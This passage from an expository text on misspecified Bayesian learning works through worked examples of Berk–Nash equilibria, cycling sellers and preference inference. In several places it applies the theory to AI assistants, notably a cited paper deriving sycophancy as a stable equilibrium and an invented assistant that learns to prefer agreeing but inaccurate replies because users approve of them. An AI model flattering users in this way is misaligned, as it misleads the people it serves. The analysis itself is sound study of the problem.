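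Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists whenever the possible actions and outcomes are finite in number and the hypotheses meet mild conditions. The main one, roughly, is that the hypotheses don't rule out things that actually happen. They also prove that behaviour which converges must converge to an equilibrium. For a single action the argument takes three steps:

- If the agent settles on action a, then after long enough nearly all of its data come from a.
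- By an extension of Berk's theorem, its belief then concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit the feedback from a.
- The agent kept choosing a while its belief approached this limit. Expected payoffs change smoothly with belief, so a must still be a best choice in the limit.

Both conditions then hold. The theorem describes what the agent's behaviour must look like if it settles, but does not guarantee that it will settle or that the agent can reach every equilibrium.

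### A worker who misjudges their own ability

Esponda and Pouzo take one of their examples from work by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack. A worker chooses an effort a and produces an output of (α* + a) · θ* plus random noise, where α* is the worker's true ability and θ* is the return to effort. The worker tries to learn θ*, but is certain that their ability is α, which is higher than α*, and no evidence can change this belief.

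At effort a, the return that best fits the output is

θ = θ* · (α* + a) / (α + a)

The worker's estimate of the return is always lower than the true value, because output falls short of what their supposed ability would produce and they can attribute the shortfall only to the return. In equilibrium, the worker chooses the effort at which the burden of one more unit equals the benefit they expect from it.

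In an invented example, a worker has an ability of 1 but is certain it is 3. Average output is (ability + effort) × return, the true return is 2, and an effort of a costs a²/2, so the best effort equals the return. The worker starts with the correct belief about the return, chooses the optimal effort of 2, and expects an output of (3 + 2) × 2 = 10. The average is actually (1 + 2) × 2 = 6. With ability fixed at 3, an output of 6 implies a return of 6/5 = 1.2, so the worker cuts effort to 1.2. Average output at that effort is 4.4, which implies a return of about 1.05, and the worker cuts effort again. Effort and the estimated return both approach 1, half their correct values, and average output minus cost falls from 4 to 3.5.

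The worker therefore began with the right belief about the return and the right effort, and learning made both wrong. The mistake is also hard to recognise at the resting point, because the worker's predictions are correct on average as long as the effort stays at 1. At that effort, the worker expects an output of (3 + 1) × 1 = 4, and the true average is (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. At an effort of 2, the worker would expect (3 + 2) × 1 = 5, but the true average is (1 + 2) × 2 = 6.

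An assistant built to assume that its drafts are better than they are could go wrong in the same way. It may conclude from middling ratings that careful work is wasted on this user.

### A seller who cannot settle on a price

The overconfident worker's beliefs eventually settle, but Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studied a seller whose beliefs keep cycling. Esponda and Pouzo work out a version with two prices.

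The seller sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and only 2 units at a price of 10, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The seller believes that average sales follow a straight line, α − β × price, and considers values of α from 33 to 40 and of β from 3 to 3.5. A line with α = 42 and β = 4 fits both prices exactly, so the seller has the right kind of model, but its ranges stop slightly short of the correct values.

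Suppose the seller always charges 2. The only line in the set that gives 34 sales at that price has α = 40 and β = 3. It predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 compared with 68 at a price of 2, so the seller wants to switch. If the seller always charges 10, every line that fits 2 sales at that price predicts a revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, compared with 20 at a price of 10, so the seller wants to switch back. Neither price can be an equilibrium on its own, so the seller never settles on one.

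That leaves a mixture, and both prices can survive in it only if the seller expects the same revenue from each. Setting 2(α − 2β) equal to 10(α − 10β) gives α = 12β. If the seller charges the high price only rarely, the best-fitting line has α at its upper limit of 40, so β has to be 10/3. Let s be the share of high prices. Minimizing the weighted misfit with α = 40 gives

β = (3 + 92s) / (1 + 24s)

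and this equals 10/3 when s = 1/36. No other mixture satisfies both conditions.

Esponda and Pouzo also show that the seller's share of high prices converges to 1/36 with probability 1. When the share is below 1/36, the fitted line is flat enough to make the high price look better, so the share rises. When it is above 1/36, the line is steep enough to make the low price look better, so the share falls. The adjustment can be slow because the share is an average over the whole past. If the seller starts with ten high prices, it takes 350 low ones to bring the share down to 1/36. The seller switches between prices because the one that looks better keeps changing, not because they deliberately randomize.

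In this example, the error lowers average revenue by only 2%, from 68 to 66.7. The fitted line also predicts an average revenue of 66.7, so the seller earns what it expects. But the line is wrong at both prices. It predicts 33.3 sales at the low price instead of the true 34, and 6.7 at the high price instead of the true 2.

### Which learners settle

The seller in Nyarko's problem would have converged on the best price if the model had been correct. When an agent's model is wrong, its action, the long-run share of time it spends on each action, and its belief may each converge or not, and the general results cover them separately.

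Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, prove that an agent's belief is eventually close to the best fit for the shares of its past actions, whether or not those shares converge. This makes it possible to study agents whose actions never settle by tracking only the shares, as in the argument about 1/36. The belief converges to an equilibrium belief if the only unknown is a single number between 0 and 1, there is always exactly one best fit, and there are finitely many equilibrium beliefs. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence for agents with continuous ranges of actions, again when a single number summarizes the belief.

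Whether an agent's action shares converge also depends on how many actions it has. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, show that with two actions the shares of a myopic agent converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, apart from coincidental ties among hypotheses. With three actions, even the shares can cycle. Esponda and colleagues construct an agent whose three actions each push the feedback in a different direction, although the agent thinks its actions have no effect on the feedback. Its best response to the feedback from action 1 is action 2, its best response to the feedback from action 2 is action 3, and its best response to the feedback from action 3 is action 1. Equal shares are the only equilibrium, but the shares converge to it with probability zero. They cycle forever, and each cycle takes longer than the last because new feedback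 has to outweigh a longer past.

Li and Oikonomou show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fast general method can find even an approximate Berk–Nash equilibrium when there are three or more actions. It is therefore unlikely that any simple learning rule reliably reaches one.

When there are several equilibria, chance may decide which one an agent reaches. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a setting in which two wrong hypotheses each recommend an action whose feedback supports that hypothesis. Thompson sampling, which in the last section protected an agent from never trying a good option, here settles permanently on one of the two actions, with a definite probability for each.

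Even a small misspecification can lead an agent to the wrong belief. Esponda and Pouzo describe an example from Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which someone chooses how much effort to put into testing their own ability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of success is 0.30 plus effort times ability, where ability is either 0.2 or 0.6, but the person thinks the base rate is 0.28. If ability is 0.2 and effort is 0.5, the true chance of success is 0.40. Low ability predicts 0.38 and high ability predicts 0.58, so the evidence favours the truth. But as the person becomes surer that ability is low, further testing seems less worthwhile and effort drops. At an effort of 0.05, the true chance is 0.31, low ability predicts 0.29, and high ability predicts 0.31. The evidence now favours the wrong answer, and it does so whenever the person gets close to believing the right one. The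 person ends up convinced of high ability whatever the truth is. Frick, Iijima and Ishii show that this can happen however small the error in the base rate, because an agent that cuts its testing towards zero as it grows surer will eventually test so little that the error outweighs the effect of ability on the results.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. In its model, an action is a response, the feedback is a user's reaction or a reward, and the hypothesis set fails to separate approval from accuracy. The paper derives that sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, can be a stable equilibrium or one phase of an endless cycle, depending on the rewards. It also uses a looser concept than equilibrium that covers cycles. The procedure starts with all possible actions, deletes any that is not a best choice under some belief that best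 fits data from the remaining actions, and repeats. Any action that an agent keeps taking in the long run must survive this procedure. For the two-price seller both prices survive, so the procedure can be much less informative than an equilibrium.

The derivation assumes an agent that holds explicit hypotheses, comes to believe the best-fitting ones and acts on them. Qiu and colleagues found that most language models barely improved after one round of feedback, so this assumption may not hold for them. The theory is probably a better guide to the pressure that such feedback exerts than to what a particular model will do.

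### What the theory takes as given

In all these examples, the agent reasons correctly within its hypothesis set but never considers hypotheses outside it. Esponda and Pouzo state that the literature they review assumes the agent doesn't consider that its model might be wrong, and that no observation directly refutes the model.

Bayes' rule cannot reveal that all of an agent's hypotheses are false, because it only compares them with one another. Suppose an agent tossing a fair coin considers only two chances of heads possible, 0.9 and 0.95, and initially thinks them equally likely. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it favours 0.9 by about 75 trillion to 1. But if the chance of heads really were 0.9, the probability of getting exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses would be about 5 in 10^24. Both hypotheses fit the data very badly, but the agent's final probabilities don't show this because they are rescaled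 to add up to 1. The agent would need a separate model check to detect the poor fit.

Such a check could find much more in the seller's case than in the worker's. The worker has settled on a level of effort at which their predictions are right on average. The seller assumes that sales vary around the line with a standard deviation of 1, so at the equilibrium mixture, sales at the high price fall short of the prediction by an average of 4.7 standard deviations. This happens about once in every 36 sales periods, and each time the seller only adjusts the line.

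## When patience corrects a mistaken agent and when it keeps it cycling

The two-price seller in the last section always charged whichever price looked better at the time. A patient seller would also consider what it could learn from each price, but it would have to calculate the value of learning from hypotheses that are all false. Its tests may lead it to a better price, or they may continue forever without reaching a conclusion.

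### Three actions and two wrong hypotheses

Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which the discount rate determines whether a mistaken agent keeps cycling. A seller chooses among a low, a middle and a high price, coded as −1, 0 and 1. The seller considers two hypotheses possible. Under H, the high price is best, and price a earns an average of −a(a − 2) per unit of time. Under L, the low price is best, and price a earns −a(a + 2). In truth, price a earns −a² − 0.3.

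| | Action −1 | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis H | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hypothesis L | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Truth | −1.3 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

The middle action is actually the best, but under each hypothesis one of the extreme actions is better. Time is continuous, so the agent can switch actions at any moment. It observes its accumulated payoff plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ over one unit of time.

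Let p be the probability that the agent gives to H. Action 1 then has an expected payoff of 4p − 3, action −1 has 1 − 4p, and action 0 has 0. A myopic agent therefore chooses action 0 whenever p is between 1/4 and 3/4.

### Which way the belief drifts

How much an action teaches the agent depends on how far apart the two predictions are, compared with the noise. Fudenberg and colleagues define the informativeness of action a as

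I(a) = (payoff under H − payoff under L) / σ

This is 4/σ for action 1, −4/σ for action −1 and 0 for action 0. A positive value means the agent treats a high payoff as evidence for H, and a negative value means it treats a high payoff as evidence for L. After action 0, the payoff is not evidence for either, so the belief does not change.

The true payoff determines where the belief goes on average. Per unit of time, the log odds of H change by an average of

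I(a) × (true payoff − midpoint of the two predictions) / σ

which equals the KL divergence of L from the truth minus that of H. For action 1 the predictions are 1 and −3, and their midpoint is −1. The true payoff of −1.3 is slightly below it and therefore closer to what L predicts. The log odds of H drift down by 1.2/σ² per unit of time. For action −1 the same calculation gives an upward drift of 1.2/σ². Each extreme action thus produces evidence for the hypothesis that recommends the other one.

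A resting point is a belief that the agent's best action leaves unchanged. Certainty of H and certainty of L are both resting points, and there may also be a range of them in between, where the agent prefers action 0. Fudenberg and colleagues call a resting point attracting if the agent has a positive chance of ending up there, and repelling otherwise.

Any middle range is attracting. Noise can carry the belief into the range even against the drift, and once the agent chooses action 0, nothing moves the belief out again. Certainty corresponds to infinite log odds, so the belief reaches it only if the drift keeps pushing it that way. In this example, the drift near both ends points back towards the middle, so both ends are repelling. Whether the agent settles therefore depends on whether it has a middle range.

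### The critical discount rate

At a 50–50 belief, both extreme actions have an expected payoff of −1, so testing costs 1 per unit of time compared with action 0. To see what the agent gains from testing, suppose it always takes the extreme action that currently looks better. Solving the continuous-time version of the Bellman equation gives the value of information from this policy as a discounted average per unit of time:

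2 / √(1 + rσ²/2)

where r is the discount rate. As r approaches 0 the value approaches 2, because a very patient agent expects to find out which hypothesis is true and then earn 1 instead of −1. The value exceeds the cost of 1 exactly when r is below 6/σ². Testing looks least attractive at 50–50, so an agent with a discount rate below 6/σ² never chooses action 0 at any belief.

Above the critical rate, the agent has a middle range and settles on action 0 with probability 1. The range widens as the agent becomes less patient, from 0.4–0.6 at r = 16/σ² to 0.25–0.75 for a myopic agent.

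An agent needs more patience to keep testing when feedback is noisier, because doubling σ cuts the critical discount rate to a quarter. With σ = 10 the critical rate is 0.06, which gives an effective horizon (1/r in continuous time) of about 17 units of time. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per unit of time would settle, while one with 0.99 would keep testing.

The patient agent never stops switching between the two extremes. While it favours H, it takes action 1, gets lower payoffs than H predicts, and gradually shifts to L. It then takes action −1 and gradually shifts back to H. The drift is weak compared with the noise, so the belief moves far from the middle before it returns. In the long run, the agent spends half its time more than 99% sure of one of the two false hypotheses.

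Both extreme actions give a reward of −1.3, so the patient agent averages −1.3, while the agent that settled on action 0 averages −0.3. Patience therefore lowers the average reward by 1.0 per unit of time, which the patient agent doesn't foresee. At r = 1/σ², it expects a discounted average of at least 0.63 whatever its current belief.

The payoff lost to patience does not depend on the 0.3 in the true payoff function. If that function were −a² − 0.01, the patient agent would earn −1.01 and the settled one −0.01. The critical rate would also stay at 6/σ², because the agent calculates it only from its two hypotheses.

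If one of its hypotheses were correct, a sufficiently patient agent would learn the best action, and the value of further tests would go to zero. In this example, none of the hypotheses is correct. The agent's belief keeps returning to 50–50, where the value of information is as high after a million units of time as at the start. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the cycling doesn't rule out the agent's model, because every sequence of payoffs is possible under it.

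### The writing assistant as an illustration

The writing assistant from the first section can illustrate the example, with short, medium and long replies as actions −1, 0 and 1 and a user who in fact dislikes both extremes. This is only an illustration, because the theorem assumes continuous time and normally distributed noise, while the assistant gets one good or bad rating per reply. But the assistant's case is simple enough to work out directly.

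The assistant starts undecided between "wants detail" and "wants brevity", and each rating of a long or short reply multiplies or divides the odds by four. The odds are therefore always even or at least 4 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. At 4 to 1 or more, the assistant prefers the reply that fits the favoured hypothesis. At even odds, an assistant with a discount factor above 0.56 considers a test worthwhile, so it never sends a medium reply.

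This user gives good ratings to 40% of long replies, so while the assistant favours "wants detail", the odds on that belief fall more often than they rise. Once they drop below even, the assistant sends short replies, which also get good ratings 40% of the time, and the odds rise again. In the long run, the patient assistant gets good ratings 40% of the time, whereas a myopic assistant that always sends medium replies gets them 60% of the time. More than half the time, the patient assistant is at least 94% sure of a false belief about the user.

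With a user who actually wants detail, the patient assistant ends up sending long replies and gets good ratings 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the myopic one. This gain of 0.2 per reply is as large as the loss with the other user. The assistant can't tell in advance which will happen, because it calculates the same value for a test with both users.

### When patience helps although both hypotheses are false

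Patience can help an agent even when all its hypotheses are false. If the actions and hypotheses stay the same but the true payoff is −a(a − 2) − 0.3a², action 1 pays 0.7, action 0 pays 0 and action −1 pays −3.3. Hypothesis H overstates the payoffs of actions 1 and −1 by 0.3 each, but is much closer to the truth than L for both. The log odds of H therefore rise by an average of 6.8/σ² per unit of time after action 1 and 9.2/σ² after action −1.

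By the same theorem, certainty of H is now attracting and certainty of L is still repelling. An agent with a discount rate below 6/σ² has no middle range, so it ends up taking action 1 and earns 0.7.

A myopic agent that starts with p between 1/4 and 3/4 chooses action 0 and stays there, earning 0. If it starts below 1/4, it takes action −1, and the evidence raises p until it reaches 1/4. The agent then switches to action 0, although further evidence would have led it to the best action. Even if it starts at p = 0.9 and takes the best action from the beginning, it has a 39% chance of an unlucky run that lowers p to 3/4, where it also switches to action 0.

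### Uniform best explanations

Fudenberg and colleagues call a hypothesis a uniform best explanation if it fits best whatever the agent does. In the second version of the example, H is a uniform best explanation because it predicts the payoff better than L does for both informative actions. The first version has none, because H fits better after action −1 and L fits better after action 1.

If there is a uniform best explanation, the agent's belief converges at every discount rate. Each informative action moves the belief towards the same hypothesis, so the agent either becomes nearly certain of that hypothesis or stops learning where it prefers an uninformative action. A true hypothesis is always a uniform best explanation, and it remains so if the true payoffs of the informative actions change slightly. A patient agent whose best hypothesis is slightly wrong therefore still ends up believing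 it.

In the last section's example of someone testing their own ability, an arbitrarily small error led to the wrong belief because the person could reduce their effort towards zero, until the results depended more on the error than on their ability. The agent here cannot do the equivalent, because it has a short list of actions and its two hypotheses differ by 4 on every informative one.

A uniform best explanation guarantees that the belief converges, but the agent may still end up with a suboptimal action. For example, suppose the true payoff is −a(a − 2) − c·a², where c is the amount by which H overstates the payoff of each extreme action. Action 0 has payoff 0 for every c.

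| Error c | True payoff of action 1 | What the patient agent does in the long run | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Takes action 1 for good | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Takes action 1 for good | −0.5 |
| 2.3 | −1.3 | Keeps switching, with action 1 about 93% of the time | −1.56 |

At c = 1.5, H is still a uniform best explanation, and the patient agent becomes certain of it. But the action that is optimal under H yields 0.5 less than action 0, so the agent would have done better by never testing. For any c between 1 and 2, the belief converges at every discount rate, but the patient agent ends up with a lower payoff than one that settles on action 0. At c = 2, the true payoff of action 1 reaches the midpoint of the two predictions, and from there on the patient agent's belief no longer converges.

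Belief can also converge without a uniform best explanation. Suppose the truth in the first version were −a² + 0.3 instead of −a² − 0.3. Each extreme action would then pay −0.7, which is closer to the prediction of the hypothesis that recommends that action. A patient agent that starts at 50–50 would become certain of H or L, with equal chances, and keep earning −0.7, even though action 0 would pay 0.3.

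The belief that best fits the data may not lead to the best payoff, which is easiest to see with a single uncertain option. Fudenberg and colleagues study an agent that chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option whose average payoff it believes is either high or low. If the true average is closer to the low value, the agent eventually gives up on the risky option with probability 1. If it is closer to the high value, the agent has a positive chance of staying with the risky option for good. The safe payoff influences when the agent gives up, but not which of these two cases applies.

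Suppose the safe option pays 0.7 and the risky one pays 0.6, but the agent believes the risky one pays either 1 or 0 and starts with a probability of 0.8 on 1. A myopic agent gives up on the risky option as soon as this probability falls to 0.7, and it has a 10% chance of staying with that worse option forever. An agent patient enough to continue until the probability falls to 0.1 has a 51% chance of doing so. If the safe option instead pays 0.3 and the risky one pays 0.4, the agent always abandons the better option eventually, and more patience only delays this.

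### More patience never stops the cycling

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if an agent's belief converges at one discount rate, it also converges at every higher rate, where the agent is less patient. More patience can therefore cause an agent that would have settled to cycle, but it never makes a cycling agent settle.

The proof first considers beliefs close to certainty, where every agent, however patient, takes the action that is best under the hypothesis it favours. The discount rate therefore doesn't affect whether the ends of the belief range are attracting. At intermediate beliefs, a more patient agent values its future at least as highly as a less patient one, because a lower discount rate affects its decisions in the same way as less noisy feedback. If a less patient agent prefers testing to the uninformative action at every belief, so does a more patient one.

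Patience makes no difference to the long-run outcome if every available action is informative. Without the uninformative action 0, the agent in the first version cycles between −1 and 1 at every discount rate, and even a myopic agent earns −1.3. The writing assistant that could send only short or long replies never settled for the same reason, although it was myopic. A reply that teaches a mistaken agent nothing can give it a safe action to settle on.

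### Where a patient agent can settle

The theorem behind these examples covers only two hypotheses. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) allow any number of hypotheses, as long as there are finitely many actions and possible outcomes. They prove that if the agent eventually repeats one action forever, that action must be a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, whatever the discount factor.

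In an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium, the action must be a best choice under at least one belief over the hypotheses that best fit its feedback. The uniform version is stricter when several hypotheses tie for the best fit. If the tied hypotheses are grouped by their prediction about the action, then for every group, the action must have the highest immediate payoff under at least one belief confined to that group.

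A seller who can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 illustrates the difference. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks they are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half of all customers buy. Under the low range 37.5% would buy, and under the high range 62.5% would, so the two fit equally well. Charging 5 is an ordinary equilibrium because 5 is the best price under the high range, but the equilibrium is not uniform because the best price under the low range is 4.

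If the seller keeps charging 5, each sale multiplies the odds of the high range by 5/3 and each refusal divides them by 5/3. The odds wander without settling, as they did for the agent that thought a fair coin's chance of heads was either 0.25 or 0.75. Sooner or later a run of refusals convinces the seller of the low range, and it cuts the price to 4. At that price 75% of customers buy, exactly the share expected under the high range, so the seller eventually goes back to 5.

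The general proof uses the same idea. If an agent kept taking one action, the observed frequencies of outcomes would approach the true ones, but with random deviations that shrink only as one over the square root of time. These deviations would favour each of the tied hypotheses infinitely often, and they would be large enough to shift the agent's belief toward the favoured hypothesis. If a different action is best under any of the tied hypotheses, the agent will therefore eventually switch.

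In the three-action example with a true payoff of −a² − 0.3, action 0 is the only uniform equilibrium. A patient agent rejects action 0, so it has no action left to settle on.

### Actions that patience cannot dislodge

Some mistaken actions persist however patient the agent is. Fudenberg and colleagues call an equilibrium uniformly strict if its action is the only best choice under every belief over the best-fitting hypotheses. In that case, an agent that starts out almost sure of those hypotheses will, with high probability, take that action forever, whatever its discount factor. Such an agent expects to learn too little from other actions to make up for their lower expected payoff.

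At c = 1.5 in the table above, action 1 is uniformly strict. It is the only best choice for an agent certain of H, and its feedback keeps supporting H. Action 0 is not uniformly strict, because an agent certain of either hypothesis would choose a different action. Patience can therefore move an agent away from action 0 but not from action 1, even though action 0 has the higher payoff.

The discount factor also stops mattering if the agent thinks its actions don't affect what it observes. In another example from the same work, a seller chooses an output of 1 or 2, and a competitor sees this choice before choosing between the same two levels. The competitor produces 2 with probability 2/3 if the seller produces 1, and with probability 1/3 if the seller produces 2. The seller earns its output times (4.5 − total output), which averages 1.83 if it produces 1 and 2.33 if it produces 2.

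The seller wrongly believes that the competitor can't see its choice. While it produces 1, it observes an average competing output of 5/3 and assumes that this would stay the same if it produced 2. It therefore expects to earn only 1.67 from producing 2, so it keeps producing 1. Being more patient gives it no reason to try 2, because it thinks it would learn the same about the competitor either way. The seller has a positive chance of getting stuck this way from any starting belief that excludes none of its hypotheses. An assistant might get stuck too if it regarded users' terse messages as a fixed habit when its own short replies had made them terse.

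### Why the value of information vanishes at rest

The definition of an equilibrium uses only immediate payoffs, even for a patient agent. Esponda and Pouzo explain this with a condition called weak identification, which holds if all the hypotheses that tie for the best fit make the same predictions about every action the agent still takes.

Under weak identification, feedback from those actions can't shift probability among the tied hypotheses. The agent's belief stays the same whichever of these actions it takes, so the future term in the Bellman equation is equal for all of them and doesn't affect the choice between them. An action the agent no longer takes may still be informative. But information never has negative value in such problems, so an agent that rejects the action with that value included would also reject it on immediate payoff alone. Any point where a patient agent comes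 to rest is therefore also an equilibrium for a myopic agent, though patience can rule out some myopic equilibria.

The cycling agent shows what happens without weak identification. It takes actions 1 and −1 half the time each, and at these shares the two hypotheses fit equally well but make opposite predictions about each action. These long-run shares are not a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because only a 50–50 belief makes the two extreme actions equally good, and at that belief action 0 has a higher immediate payoff than either. The agent keeps taking the extreme actions because it still values the information they provide.

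### When actions also change the situation

In all of these examples, an action affects only the current payoff and what the agent learns. In other problems, an action may also change the situation the agent faces next. For instance, a careless reply might leave a user less willing to explain what they want. A Markov decision process represents this situation with a state, which changes from one step to the next depending on the action.

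Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, ask whether a learning agent behaves in the long run as if its belief were fixed. They show that it does if it is sufficiently impatient and its behaviour settles down, because that behaviour is then a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Above some discount factor, their result also requires exhaustive learning, which means the agent expects that no action in any state would change its belief any further.

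They show why with an example in which an unknown number θ is 0 or 1. The agent can bet on either value and receive 1 if it is right, or take a safe payoff of 2/3. It can also pay 1/3 to enter a second round, where it chooses between a safe payoff of 2/3 and a risky investment. The second round has two possible states, and the investment would pay 3 in state A if θ were 0, or in state B if θ were 1. But state A occurs only if θ is 1, and state B only if θ is 0, so the investment never pays anything.

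An agent that updates its belief knows in advance that either state will reveal θ and show the investment to be worthless. Entering the second round is then worth at most −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3, so an undecided agent takes the safe payoff at the start. An agent whose belief stays at 50–50 would value the investment at 1.5 in either state, and would enter the second round if its discount factor were above 2/3. If the discount factor is above 3/4, no fixed belief makes the initial safe payoff the best choice, so a learning agent can settle on an action that is not a Berk–Nash equilibrium even though its hypotheses always include the truth.

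Esponda and Pouzo describe this as a negative value of experimentation. The information still doesn't harm the agent, since it lets the agent avoid a worthless investment. The value is negative only compared with the forecast of an agent that doesn't expect to learn, and that forecast is too high because the agent ignores what the state reveals about θ. The value can't be negative in problems without a changing state.

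A mistaken agent may also plan far ahead and gain nothing from it, because its hypotheses leave out the lasting effects of its actions. In another of their examples, a sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the seller believes that past sales have no influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of a sale are as follows:

| | Price 2 | Price 2.80 |
|---|---|---|
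| After a sale | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| After no sale | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A patient seller who knew this would always charge 2, which keeps sales frequent and earns 1.67 per period. The mistaken seller compares only the average sales at each price. If it always charged 2, it would come to think that 2.80 earns more, and vice versa. Among strategies that try both prices and ignore past sales, the only equilibrium is to charge each price half the time, which earns 1.52. Even a myopic seller with the right model would earn 1.60, by charging 2.80 after a sale and 2 otherwise. The mistaken seller's equilibrium is the same at every discount factor, because in its model today's price has no effect on tomorrow's demand.

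## Why more feedback does not help an agent that misreads it

The sellers in the last two sections had wrong hypotheses about demand, but they could see what they earned. An assistant never sees how much a reply benefits its user, so it has to infer this from feedback. If it misreads that feedback, as it did with the user who rewarded replies for looking thorough, waiting for more feedback only gives it more evidence to misread.

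### The usual feedback model

Research on learning preferences from behaviour usually assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often. In the version that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* uses, slightly simplified, the probability of a choice is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β · r_θ(c′))

C is the set of options the person chooses from, c is the option they pick, and r_θ(c) is its value to them if their preferences are θ. The sum runs over every option c′ in C. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, they pick it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The agent updates its beliefs about θ after each choice using Bayes' rule.

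Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from behaviour, and is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. They conclude that every usable model will be wrong to some extent, and that the important question is how much damage the error does.

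### An agent that takes approval as benefit

Suppose a user holds some mistaken opinions. The assistant can give accurate replies that contradict these opinions or inaccurate replies that agree with them. In this invented example, the user approves 50% of the accurate replies and 70% of the inaccurate ones, although the accurate ones are better for the user. The assistant assumes that approval reflects benefit.

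After 100 replies of each kind, the expected difference in approval is 0.2, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in that difference) of √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.068. The assistant therefore ranks the inaccurate replies higher by about 3 standard errors. After 1,000 replies of each kind, the standard error is 0.021 and the gap is about 9 standard errors. With only ten of each, the accurate replies would have had a 12% chance of coming out ahead.

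Exploration makes this worse, because an algorithm that is better at finding what users approve of sends this user fewer accurate replies. A myopic assistant that initially expects accurate replies to get more approval may keep sending them and never discover that agreement gets 70% approval. A patient assistant tests agreement and switches to it. UCB1, the optimistic algorithm described earlier, would send the accurate reply less and less often.

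A strong initial belief that accurate replies serve the user better doesn't help for long. Suppose the assistant compares two hypotheses. Under the first, accurate replies serve the user better and get 70% approval, while agreeing ones get 50%. Under the second, the reverse is true. If the user's ratings match the second hypothesis, each pair of ratings, one for each kind of reply, adds an average of 0.17 to its log odds. An assistant that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the first will typically be undecided after about 27 pairs. With starting odds of a million to one, it takes about 82.

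Armstrong makes this point in general terms in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* He argues that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because almost the whole problem lies in the rule that connects behaviour to preferences. The usual rule is that people know what they want and pursue it with some random error. If people are biased and only partly aware of what they want, almost any prior leads to bad conclusions under that rule. He would instead use a joint prior over preferences and the ways people act on them.

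Armstrong also expects an agent with a bad rule to push people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. A critic commenting on the essay replies that this doesn't follow for an assistance game, in which the agent and the person share one fixed reward function that only the person knows. A Bayesian agent can't expect its belief to move in a direction it chooses, so it has no reason to rig its own learning. But the critic accepts that the agent would still learn the wrong preferences and act on them.

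### Preferences and irrationality cannot be separated by behaviour alone

An assistant with a joint prior could consider the possibility that users approve of whatever agrees with them. The ratings would then no longer mislead it, but they wouldn't tell it what the user wants either. Each row below predicts 50% approval for accurate replies and 70% for agreeing ones:

| What the user wants | How the user rates |
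|---|---|
| Agreement | Approves more often of what serves them better |
| Accuracy | Approves more often of what confirms their opinion |
| Nothing in particular | Approves at these two rates out of habit |
| To avoid agreement | Approves more often of what serves them worse |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this ambiguity is universal. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

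Observing more behaviour doesn't narrow this down, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They then apply a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the agent does, it can't rule out a reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior can't tell us whether they have a given set of preferences or the opposite ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of planner and reward function. Reversing the signs of both, so that a person who wants the opposite also plans in the opposite way, adds only a few symbols to the program. Some absurd pairs are also among the simplest, such as a person who wants nothing and acts out of habit, or a perfectly rational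 person who wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.

They argue that a sensible description of a person is longer because it has to specify each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine, and a full description would have to include such differences. This argument is a conjecture with qualitative support, and the proofs about simplicity depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

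The result shows only that an agent cannot learn preferences from behaviour without any assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about people's rationality would let an agent infer the rest from enough data. They note that people routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes and often agree, which they could not do without shared assumptions.

In the approval example, one such assumption might be that users want correct answers to arithmetic questions. The assistant could then measure how much approval it loses by correcting a user's wrong sum, and allow for that loss when it interprets ratings on other topics. This works only if people dislike being contradicted about as much on those topics as they do in arithmetic. A different kind of evidence, such as whether the user's project later succeeded, could also distinguish between explanations that fit the ratings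 equally well.

Learning the biases from data has proved difficult. According to Skalse and Abate's overview, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps, and reported significant practical obstacles.

### How wrong the human model can be

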